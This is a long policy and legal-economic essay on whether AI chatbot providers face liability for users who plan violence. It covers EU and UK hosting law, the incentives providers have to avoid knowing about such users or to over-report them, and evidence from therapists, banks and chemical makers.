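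Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. A notice creates knowledge of a particular item if it is detailed enough for a careful provider to see, without detailed legal analysis, that the item is illegal. A vague complaint does not necessarily create that knowledge. This rule is clearer than American negligence law about when a warning counts. A classifier's flag differs from a notice, though, because a person who sends a notice has usually seen the content, while a classifier has only scored it.

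A separate rule, Article 18, comes closest to the survivors' complaint. If a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the authorities. The rule covers likely future crimes, even if they are not imminent. If it had applied to OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, the company would have had to explain why those conversations raised no suspicion. The duty begins only when the service becomes aware of such information, so an unread alert probably would not trigger it.

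The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, developed much of this law before the Act existed. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company complained that eBay users were selling counterfeit and unauthorised products. The court held that eBay would lose its protection if it had played an active part that gave it knowledge or control, for example by helping sellers optimise or promote their listings. Even a passive service would lose protection in a damages case if it was aware of facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have identified the illegality". It could become aware of such facts through its own investigation or a notice.

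Under that wording, which resembles negligence, a court asks what a careful operator would have concluded from the facts, but only if the company was aware of them. As with the "red flag" test, a company can be liable for failing to understand what it saw, but not for failing to look.

The Court of Justice confirmed that limit in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the owner of a file-storage service over medical textbooks. The court held that a service loses protection only if it knows or is aware of specific illegal content. YouTube did not gain that knowledge merely by using software to detect infringing videos, and this part of the ruling helps a provider that scans conversations.

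On copyright, however, the court went much further than the US Supreme Court later did in *Cox*. It held that a platform can infringe directly if it knows or ought to know, in general, that users are sharing protected works illegally and it does not adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. General knowledge can therefore create an obligation to use a detector. This holding covers only copyright, and the EU has since passed a stricter copyright rule for large sharing platforms.

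Britain has kept a version of the older EU hosting protection and added the Online Safety Act 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. The Act requires services to use proportionate systems to deal with illegal content and to remove it swiftly once they become aware of it. A provider judges content to be illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the person's state of mind, and no reason to think a defence would succeed.

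The judgment must rest on all the relevant information reasonably available to the provider. What is reasonably available depends on the provider's size and capacity, and on whether people, software or both make the judgment. The test could therefore be stricter for a large company with trained reviewers. An alert alone could not support an inference that a user intends to kill, but the conversation behind it might. If the system fails, the provider usually faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, rather than having to pay damages to a victim.

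### Which rules could apply to a model provider

An AI provider stores a user's messages as a host does, but it also supplies the replies, so it can be an intermediary for the messages and the author of the replies.

| Rule | Could it cover a model provider directly? | Its place in a lawsuit over a shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Probably for users' messages, though its application to generated text is unsettled | A possible defence, weaker against a claim that the provider should have called the police |
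| US copyright safe harbour and "red flag" test | Yes, for infringing files that users store | Analogy only |
| *Tiffany v. eBay* | Yes, if users sell counterfeits through the service | Analogy only |
| *Cox v. Sony* | Yes, for users' copyright infringement | Analogy only |
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* | Yes, in suits over international terrorism | Persuasive on other aiding-and-abetting claims |
| US trafficking statute and *Doe v. Reddit* | Yes, if the provider benefits from a trafficking venture | Analogy only |
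| Digital Services Act, Articles 6–8 and 16 | Probably for material that users store, but not for what the provider itself supplies | A possible defence in the EU to claims about users' content |
| Online Safety Act | Yes, if users can share content with one another or the chatbot searches the web | A regulator's standard, useful as evidence of what is reasonable |

The Digital Services Act's protection for hosts does not cover information that the company provides itself. A provider would struggle to argue that the gunman supplied sentences its own model wrote, even though he prompted them. Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the Act, but that does not settle how the Act treats Claude's replies. Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed, did not cover one-to-one chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content. In February 2026, the government announced that it would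 extend the Act's illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots.

Even the copyright rules apply only in part to AI providers. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users infringe. But if a model itself reproduces a protected song, the owner may argue that the provider made the copy, and *Cox* limits only liability for infringement by others.

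The provider in the survivors' case could still argue that the specific-knowledge requirement in these decisions should apply to it, because a company that needn't search its listings for counterfeit silver shouldn't have to search its customers for people planning a killing. The survivors could answer that courts developed the requirement to protect lawful listings and videos from removal, and that reading an alert removes nothing. They could add that *Tiffany* and *Viacom* concerned lost sales. Negligence law requires more care as the possible harm grows, and a jury could expect a company to look harder for a planned killing than for counterfeit goods.

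## Why a provider might avoid knowing

A provider that had never scanned the gunman's conversations would be in a stronger legal position than one that scanned them and left the alert unopened. The survivors would have no flag to point to, no error rates to put before a jury and no reviewers to question. Prodigy lost *Stratton Oakmont* for a related reason, since its efforts to screen posts made it liable for them. AI providers can limit what they know in several ways, each with a respectable justification, which makes a bad motive hard to prove.

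### Seven ways to know less

| Practice | Legitimate reason | What the provider gains in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Not scanning for violence | Users' privacy and the cost of false alarms | No flag exists |
| Deleting logs quickly | Privacy, less for hackers to steal, and data-protection law | The text is gone before anyone sues |
| Employing few reviewers | Cost, and fewer strangers reading private conversations | Alerts stay unread, so no employee has actual knowledge |
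| Defining a threat narrowly | Fewer police visits to innocent people | Reviewers seldom reach the conclusion that could trigger a duty |
| Keeping conclusions out of writing | Confidential legal advice, and caution about calling a stranger dangerous | No document shows what staff believed |
| Encrypting conversations | Protection from hackers, governments and the provider's own staff | The provider can't read what it carries |
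| Releasing the model's weights | Research, competition and customers' control of their own data | The developer receives no requests and has no accounts to review |

A provider may have two motives for deleting logs. EU data-protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, so a provider that stored every conversation indefinitely would probably break it. But if the provider in the survivors' case had deleted everything after 30 days, OpenAI's default limit for business customers' logs, the gunman's early messages would have disappeared before he attacked. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged conversations leaves future plaintiffs much more evidence.

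Zero data retention raises the same question. OpenAI wants to offer it for its frontier models, while Anthropic does not allow it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Among cloud hosts, Microsoft uses some human review, whereas Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, described abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to what users typed. Customers with confidential data want that assurance, but without human access, nobody at Amazon could learn of a planned attack by reading an alert.

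When a developer, a host and a business customer share a system, each can argue that another should have noticed the danger. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes that responsibility should follow control, so whoever sets the thresholds for monitoring and intervention owes a duty of care, and parties that share control share the duty. Lange is writing about duties to users, and a shooting victim is usually a stranger to all three companies, but a court could still use the same principle to stop them from blaming one another.

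End-to-end encryption in a messaging app lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, but a chatbot is itself the recipient and has to process the words to answer them. The nearest equivalent is to run the model on hardware that its operator can't inspect. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and says that it keeps no user data after answering a request and that Apple's staff can't see the data. In November 2025, while resisting the order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI said that its long-term plans included encrypting messages on the user's device. It added that automated systems would still look for serious dangers such as threats to life, and that a small team might review them.

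A provider can encrypt conversations and still detect misuse, because a detector can run inside the protected system and release only what it flags. Lior expects companies to build something like this if courts impose a duty to protect, making conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flags them. The extent of the company's knowledge would then depend on whether its staff could open a flagged conversation.

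The government's antitrust case over Google's search engine provides a well-documented example of a company keeping things out of writing, though it concerned competition law, not safety. The evidence showed that Google had trained employees to avoid certain terms in writing and had let many internal chats delete themselves after 24 hours. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants", but he did not sanction the company. A provider's review team could similarly avoid creating a record by using a form that lets reviewers mark "no action" but gives them nowhere to write down their concerns.

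Releasing a model's weights cuts the developer off from its users most completely, but fear of liability is least likely to explain this practice, because the developer gives away its product. Lange leaves open whether the original developer, the person running the model or neither would owe the duties in that case.

A negligence jury would not have to decide the provider's real motive, because the test of reasonable care is objective. A company can be careless even if it deletes logs to protect privacy, and deleting them to frustrate plaintiffs may not be careless if a careful company would also have deleted them. Motive matters more for punitive damages and wilful blindness.

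### Liability and the value of information

Economists have studied when a liability rule gives people a reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) is the standard starting point. In its model, someone does not know whether their activity might cause small or large harm, and can investigate before deciding how much to spend on precautions.

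Under strict liability, parties pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Investigating a risk lets them spend more on precautions when the danger is large and less when it is small, and they keep all the savings. Shavell concluded that they will investigate whenever doing so is worthwhile for society as a whole.

Under negligence, the result depends on what the court compares their conduct with. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, set out four versions of the rule:

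- Failing to investigate is negligent in itself, however much the person spent on precautions.
- The court expects the precautions that an informed person would have taken, even if investigating was not worth the cost.
- The court expects those precautions only if investigating was worth the cost.
- The court expects only the precautions that were reasonable given what the person actually knew.

The second version can make people investigate too much, according to a companion paper by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, because an informed person who meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. The third version gives roughly the right incentive to investigate, while the fourth can reward people for staying ignorant.

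Suppose that a provider doesn't know whether its users are a low-risk or a high-risk population, and that each is equally likely. Suppose also that reasonable monitoring would cost $1 million a year for a low-risk population, $10 million for a high-risk one, and $4 million for a provider that doesn't know which it has. A provider that investigates will spend $5.5 million a year on average. Under the fourth rule, a provider is safe from liability whether or not it investigates, so not finding out saves it an average of $1.5 million a year and leaves victims in high-risk populations less protected. A provider saves money this way whenever informed care costs more on average than uninformed care, for instance because reasonable spending rises faster than the expected harm.

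The fourth version resembles a legal standard of actual knowledge or "reason to know", which depends on the information the defendant already has. The first resembles "should have known" with a duty to investigate. These comparisons are loose because Shavell's injurer learns about the danger of its own activity, whereas a provider that opens an alert learns about one user.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can leave a company worse off for investigating its own risk, even under strict liability. A company that investigates may discover that it is high-risk and must pay more for precautions or premiums, while a company that stays ignorant can buy a policy priced for the average risk. They also show that an insurer could remove this problem under strict liability by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to those who investigate and then take the greater care that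 a high risk requires. Their model assumes that investigating reveals the truth, and they note that unreliable information is worth less, which applies strongly to an alert that is right one time in 1,100.

### When looking creates the evidence

In Shavell's model, the injurer pays under strict liability whether or not it investigated, so investigating never makes a lawsuit more likely to succeed. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) dropped that assumption. It examined companies that are liable for their employees' crimes, many of which nobody discovers unless the company looks for them.

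In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) describe two opposing effects of monitoring on a company's liability. Monitoring reduces liability by deterring some employees from breaking the law, but increases it by making the remaining offences easier for the government to discover and prove. If the second effect is larger, a company that is liable for every detected offence will not monitor at all.

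In one example, a company's employees commit five offences if it does not monitor them. The government detects one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If the company monitors, employees commit only three offences, but the government detects one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off. Raising the fine does not help, because it raises the expected fines with and without monitoring by the same proportion.

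A real chance that the government will obtain a company's records is enough to discourage the company from looking for misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman cite the case of Princeton Newport, an investment firm, in which the government used the firm's trading records and recordings of its traders' phone calls as evidence of wrongdoing. An AI provider that keeps conversations to detect violence is in much the same position as a brokerage that records calls to detect fraud.

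Arlen and Kraakman think that a duty to monitor gives companies a better incentive to monitor than strict liability does. Suppose the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. If a company that monitors properly pays no fine for the offences it fails to prevent, monitoring costs it half as much as ignoring the problem. But the court must be able to tell what proper monitoring is, and they acknowledge that uncertainty about the standard can distort a company's choices even if courts are right on average.

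Shavell and Arlen reach opposite conclusions about strict liability because they disagree about what victims can learn without the defendant's help. A shooting falls between their cases. The survivors know that they have been shot and by whom, as in Shavell's model, but they may never learn that a chatbot was involved, or that a detector flagged the conversations, unless the provider has records, as in Arlen's model. If police find the conversations on the gunman's phone, the provider gains less from having deleted its own copy, but it still gains from having no alert.

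Another difference makes the temptation to avoid knowing stronger for AI providers than for Arlen's companies. An employer is generally liable for an employee's crimes at work whether or not it knew of them, so monitoring only makes an existing liability easier to enforce. A provider is not automatically liable for its users' crimes, but it may become liable by learning of them.

### What each rule pays a provider to do

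The figures assumed earlier for the Hand formula show how this could work. They imply one attack a month, causing a $50 million loss. Reviewing every alert costs $2 million and prevents $10.8 million in losses, but reviewers mistakenly clear 18 of the 90 flagged planners, who then commit an average of 0.18 attacks a month, causing $9 million in losses.

Three more assumptions are needed about how courts behave.

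- Under an actual-knowledge rule, juries decide in a third of the cleared cases that the reviewer must have understood the danger.
- Under a predictable "should have known" rule, courts make the provider pay for every attack that a careful review would have prevented, and for nothing else.
- Under an unpredictable "should have known" rule, juries influenced by hindsight find the provider negligent in half of the cleared cases, where its logs show that someone read the messages. If the provider doesn't scan and keeps no logs, victims can prove their case only 5% of the time.

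| Rule | Provider's monthly cost if it does not look | Provider's monthly cost if it reviews every alert | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $0 | $5 million | Not looking |
| Predictable "should have known" | $10.8 million | $2 million | Looking |
| Unpredictable "should have known" | $2.5 million | $6.5 million | Not looking |

Society is better off if the provider reviews possible misuse, because review prevents the same number of attacks under either rule. But reviewing is cheaper for the provider than not reviewing only under the predictable version of "should have known." Under the unpredictable version, a careful provider pays for its reviewers and also for their mistakes, with its own logs as the evidence.

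The third row depends on the assumption that victims of a provider that does not look win 5% of the time. If they won more than 13% of the time, looking would be cheaper. Courts could raise the win rate by accepting evidence from the attacker's phone, or by holding a company's lack of records against it. If jurors were not influenced by hindsight, the cost of looking would fall to $2 million and the break-even win rate to 4%.

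A provider that scans, keeps the alerts and doesn't read them is in the worst position. The flagged planners would commit 0.9 attacks a month, and if half of the victims won by pointing to an unread alert, the provider would pay $22.5 million. It could reduce its cost to $6.5 million by hiring reviewers, or to $2.5 million by switching off the detector.

Real companies have reasons to look for misuse that the table leaves out. These include bad publicity, regulators, customers who want a safe service, and employees who would be ashamed to work for a company that ignored murder plots. Another is that a public promise to monitor may create a duty of its own.

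American law on child sexual abuse material gives some idea of how much those reasons matter. Federal law requires online services to report such material once they have actual knowledge of it, but does not require them to search for it. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports, Google made about 1.5 million, and Apple made 267. The companies' products are too different for a clean comparison, and Apple encrypted messages at a time when Facebook mostly did not. Still, the figures suggest that an actual-knowledge rule lets each company decide how much to search, and that some choose to search a great deal.

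### Therapists after *Tarasoff*

The best natural experiment with this kind of duty comes from psychotherapy. Since 1976, states have adopted duties to warn or protect at different times and in different forms. Edwards used those differences to estimate the effect on homicide in *Doing Their Duty* (2014).

The study used a fixed-effects model, which accounts for lasting differences between states by comparing each state with itself before and after its law changed. Edwards found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. If the rate is per 100,000 people, as is usual, that would mean about 40 more killings a year in a state of ten million. Edwards reports that the result held under changes to the model and in tests designed to expose a false effect.

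Two explanations are possible, with different implications for AI. Patients who know that a therapist may report them might stay away or keep quiet, and so miss treatment that would have prevented violence. The chatbot equivalent is a user who moves to a service that doesn't monitor. Alternatively, therapists might avoid the patients most likely to make them liable, which is closer to a provider that prefers not to know. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), a blog post hostile to the ruling, reposts an abstract of the 2010 working paper that mentions the incentive not to meet the most dangerous patients. The published abstract emphasises patients who forgo treatment. We can't tell the two explanations apart from a state's homicide rate.

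The size of the effect is hard to believe. Jeffrey Swanson, a sociologist who studies violence and mental illness, has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. A 5% rise in all homicides would mean that the laws added roughly as many killings as serious mental illness accounts for. Many therapy patients do not have a serious mental illness, so the result is not impossible. The blog post's headline gives 9% for the working paper, so the estimate may have changed a lot before publication.

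States did not adopt these laws at random. Many did so in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine was raising homicide in some states much more than in others, and a notorious killing could prompt both a new law and a change in how police or courts behaved. The general method can also be biased. When states adopt a law at different times, an ordinary fixed-effects model compares later adopters partly with earlier ones, and Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that this can distort the estimate if the law's effect grows or shrinks over time. Edwards published a related paper in 2013 that linked the same laws to more teenage suicides, but it uses the same design, so it is not an independent check.

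Surveys of therapists show the behaviour more directly, though on a smaller scale. In 1978, Toni Pryor Wise published a survey of California therapists in the *Stanford Law Review*. Some said they had begun to avoid questions that might reveal a danger, or had changed what they put in their records. These responses are similar to a provider not scanning for misuse, or keeping its conclusions out of writing.

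In 1984, Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch reported more reassuring results from a larger survey of psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight metropolitan areas. Most had heard of the case, although many wrongly thought it always required a warning to the victim. The ruling seemed to have made therapists more willing to warn, and the researchers found little sign that they were turning dangerous patients away. James Beck's interviews with a few dozen Massachusetts psychiatrists, published in 1982, suggested that warnings seldom damaged treatment when the psychiatrist discussed them with the patient first.

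Therapists may not admit in surveys to avoiding difficult patients, and these surveys did not track what happened to those patients. Overall, though, the evidence suggests that a duty to act on danger leads some professionals to look less hard for it, while most carry on as before. AI providers may respond more strongly than therapists did. A therapist has to listen to patients to treat them, but a company can sell a chatbot to 100 million people without any employee reading their conversations, and one decision by its managers can change how much it learns about all of them.

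### Untested chemicals

Chemical manufacturers face a similar choice. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American tort law rewards them for not testing. A plaintiff with cancer must prove that a particular product caused it, and the claim usually fails if nobody has studied the product's long-term effects. A manufacturer that pays for a study may produce the evidence the plaintiff needs. If the study finds no danger, the manufacturer gains little, because plaintiffs were already unlikely to win.

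The toxicity data available at the time fit her account. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of basic toxicity data for only 7% of them, and no such data for 43%. Factors other than liability also help explain the gaps. Tests are expensive, competitors can use the results, and the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act had let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without new testing.

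Ignorance does not always protect a manufacturer. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), the Ninth Circuit upheld an award of more than $7 million to a woman who blamed silicone breast implants for an autoimmune disease. The jury had heard that the company did too little testing and concealed what it knew. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 because of thousands of similar claims. Large studies later found no convincing link between implants and such diseases, so better research might have saved the company.

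The comparison between chemical companies and AI providers is strongest for recall, the share of dangerous users a detector catches. A provider that never estimates its recall leaves plaintiffs without evidence that a better detector would have caught the gunman. The comparison is weaker for an individual attack, because cancer can appear decades after exposure and has many possible causes, while a shooting has a known culprit whose messages may name his target. Chemical companies can also test products on animals, whereas an AI provider has to read innocent people's conversations to measure recall, which gives it a better excuse for not knowing.

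### What wilful blindness can reach

The law usually deals with deliberate ignorance through wilful blindness, which under *Global-Tech* requires both a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Supreme Court reasoned that people who do this "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts".

The lower court in *Global-Tech* had asked only whether the company was deliberately indifferent to a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose, holding that the defendant must think the fact highly probable and make some active effort to stay ignorant of it. The fryer company still lost. Its chief executive held many US patents and knew that the French company's fryer was selling well in America, and the majority thought that only a wish to deny knowledge later could explain why he had not told the lawyer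 about the copying. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not extend a statute by analogy.

The gunman's case fails the first step of the test, because neither one chance in 1,100 nor the 4% that repeated alerts would give is a high probability. Managers may be almost certain that somebody in their queue is dangerous, but the survivors have to prove what the managers believed about this one man. A provider that does not scan at all is even further from meeting the test, since it suspects no one in particular.

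The second step would also cause difficulty. Managers who tell staff to leave a certain account alone have acted deliberately, but those who hire too few reviewers, or renew a 30-day deletion policy adopted for privacy, may only have failed to find out. Judge Richard Posner drew a similar line in *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a case about a man who had rented his house to illegal gamblers. A lack of curiosity was not enough, and the government needed evidence that the man had acted to avoid learning what was going on.

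Posner later showed that encryption can count as such an act. Aimster was a file-sharing service whose operator argued that he couldn't know which songs his users were copying, because the software encrypted their exchanges. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), the Seventh Circuit held that a service can't escape liability by encrypting its traffic to avoid learning of unlawful use. Survivors suing a provider that had encrypted its chatbot would cite the case. But Aimster's tutorial used copyrighted songs as examples, and the operator produced no evidence that anyone used the service lawfully, so he would have been right to believe that any given exchange was probably illegal. An AI provider can show that almost all of its conversations are innocent, and it can point to hospitals and banks that asked for encryption. *Cox* has also weakened *Aimster* as a precedent, since knowledge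 alone no longer makes a service liable for its users' copyright infringement.

Lior predicts that courts will reject wilful blindness because there is clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring. That evidence would support a negligence claim, where a foreseeable danger from some user can be enough if the court recognises a duty, but it does not meet the *Global-Tech* test for wilful blindness about a particular user. A court could loosen the test, or ask whether the company believed that its service as a whole was concealing attackers, but that would in effect turn wilful blindness into a general duty to monitor.

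The doctrine does work against a provider that has nearly learned the truth about someone. A reviewer might read half of a conversation and see a date and a place, and her manager might then tell her to stop reading and close the file. If the manager thought the rest probably contained a plan, both parts of the test would be met.

A more accurate detector would bring more cases within the doctrine of wilful blindness. If half of a provider's flags were correct, an executive who ordered staff not to open them would believe that each person flagged was quite likely to be dangerous. Current detectors are far less accurate than that for planned violence, and a provider that worries mainly about wilful blindness has no legal reason to improve them quickly.

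## Why a provider might report or block too much

A provider can also protect itself by forwarding every alert to the police unread. Suppose a report costs $10 to send, and a provider can't be liable for what a user does after it reports him. Forwarding all 100,090 monthly flags in the running example would cost about $1 million. Under the unpredictable version of "should have known", not looking cost the provider $2.5 million a month and careful review cost $6.5 million, so reporting every flagged user would be its cheapest choice. The police would receive the names of about 1,100 innocent users for each planner.

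### Takáts's model of crying wolf

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) examines this problem in banking. It gives the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement, which relies on banks to report suspicious customers to the government.

The model covers a single money transfer. The bank can pay to monitor it, which produces a signal, sometimes wrong, that the transfer is suspicious or innocent. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether a report exists, because a short form can't convey everything the bank noticed, and it decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

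This example uses assumed figures, not Takáts's. Suppose that 10% of transfers are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring a transfer costs $50, and filing a report costs $100. Suppose also that, given the cost of investigating, the government does best to investigate each transfer just enough that its chance of uncovering the truth equals the chance that the transfer is laundering. If the bank reports only suspicious transfers, half of the reported transfers are laundering, and the government uncovers the truth about half of all those reported. A transfer that looks innocent has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, so the government has a 1.2% chance of uncovering the truth about it.

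A bank that keeps quiet about an innocent-looking transfer pays a fine only if the transfer is laundering and the government finds out. It will file a report anyway if the expected fine is more than the cost of filing. The highest fine that still leaves the bank selective is therefore:

highest workable fine = cost of a report / (chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering × chance that the government finds out)

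With these figures, that is $100 / (0.0122 × 0.0122), or about $672,000. The lowest workable fine is about $62,000, because below that the bank would save money by not monitoring.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share of reports that are correct | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor | 0 | – | 10 |
| $62,000 to $672,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 50% | 45 |
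| Above $672,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |

Reporting every transfer gives the government no more information than reporting none, and it costs the bank $150 per transfer. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this pattern an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising tax rates can eventually reduce tax revenue.

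A counterintuitive result is that the fine should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government then investigates unreported transfers more thoroughly, so a bank that missed laundering is more likely to pay the fine. If harm rose by half, both limits on the fine would fall by a third.

The same formula applies to an AI provider whose reviewers have cleared a user. On the assumed figures, 18 of about 98,000 cleared users are planners, and one planner in 100 attacks. Suppose courts make the provider pay for half of the attacks by cleared users. If each report costs the provider $10, the highest workable award is about $11 million per attack. An award covering the assumed loss of $50 million would exceed that limit, so the provider would save money by reporting even cleared users. If each report cost $50, for instance because customers left when they heard about the reports, the limit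 would rise to about $54 million, and the provider would report only the users who still looked dangerous.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank pay for the attention its report takes away from other reports, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

The model's predictions are too pessimistic for AI in one respect. A provider can send the police whole conversations instead of a short form, so officers can judge how serious a threat is. But officers still have to read the conversations, and a thousand weak reports can delay them in reaching a strong one.

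### Banks

An American bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the transaction has no lawful purpose. Regulators require banks to monitor their customers, so a bank can't avoid the duty to report by not looking. Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports and forbids the bank to tell them about the report. Almost all the harm from a mistaken report therefore falls on the customer and the government. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

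Financial institutions filed nearly 700,000 of these suspicious activity reports in 2004 and about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Takáts studied the early part of this growth. Fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports also rose, but money-laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, complained in 2005 that institutions were filing them whether or not anything was suspicious.

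This evidence is consistent with the model but does not prove it. Investigators changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and a report can help convict someone of fraud or tax evasion without appearing in the laundering statistics.

Estimates of how many reports the police use vary by source. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. These banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, and law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The banks wanted lighter rules, and the figure leaves out cases where investigators searched the government's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020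 report. More than 72% said they had used bank reports in their investigations. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigate about 10% of Europe's suspicious transaction reports further.

There is also evidence that pressure on banks can improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used data from the Bank of Italy and Italy's anti-money-laundering authority. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change elsewhere over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. The model predicts this result if Italian penalties were still below the upper limit.

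Large numbers of false reports could do more damage to violence prevention than to financial investigations. A bank report can become useful years later, when an investigator searches for a name, but a warning about a shooting is useful mainly if somebody acts on it before the shooting.

### Child abuse images and copyright

American law fines online services that knowingly fail to report child sexual abuse material and largely protects those that report in error. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the clearing house for these reports, received 36.2 million in 2023.

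Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people from the police, technology companies, the clearing house and civil society for a 2024 study. Officers said they could not tell which of their many reports were urgent. Some reports lacked basic information about the user, and others concerned memes shared in outrage or as a joke. Interviewees estimated that between 5% and 8% of reports led to an arrest. Platforms often failed to say whether an employee had looked at the file, and after *Wilson* that omission can force police to get a warrant before they open it.

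AI companies have added to the problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the more than one million AI-related reports the clearing house received in 2025 came from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected for training models. The clearing house could not act on Amazon's reports because the company did not say where it had found the images. Amazon said it had deliberately used a broad threshold that produced many false positives. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. More users and more uploaded images could explain the increase, and the count does not show how many reports were useful.

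German figures measure the quality of reports more directly. The Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports in 2024, mostly through the American clearing house, and judged 106,353 of them (52%) relevant under German criminal law. A report can also fail for lack of information, so the rest did not necessarily concern legal material. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group critical of scanning, obtained Irish police figures for 2020. Police confirmed that 852 of 4,192 reports (20%) contained abuse material and found that 471 (11%) did not.

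Copyright law shows how liability can lead a service to block too much. An online service that ignores a valid takedown notice can lose its safe harbour and face damages of up to $150,000 for each work, while removing a lawful page rarely costs it anything. Jennifer Urban and Brianna Schofield of Berkeley and Joe Karaganis of Columbia published the largest study of these notices in 2016, partly funded by Google, which receives more of them than almost anyone. In a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests in a public archive, they found that about 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In surveys and interviews, some services said they removed material even when they doubted the claim, because they feared liability.

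A questionable notice may still be correct, so 30% is an upper estimate of the share that were mistaken. Most of the requests came from automated senders and concerned search results, and wrongly deleting a search result does much less harm than a mistaken police visit.

### What AI providers have changed since February 2026

In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had begun to refine its criteria for police referrals with outside experts several months earlier. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds its detectors use for violence. None of the letter's commitments concerns people whom OpenAI reports by mistake. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called them "cold comfort", according to The Logic. Public anger is about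 the missed case, and the fine in Takáts's model is also for missed cases.

In October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Its first regular safety report is due in early 2027, but OpenAI has not listed the figures the report will contain.

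OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter come to about 67 a month. ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The assumed provider, with an eighth as many users, would make 2,072 reports a month even after reviewing its flags. OpenAI is clearly not forwarding everything, though the count alone doesn't show how many of the 200 people were dangerous.

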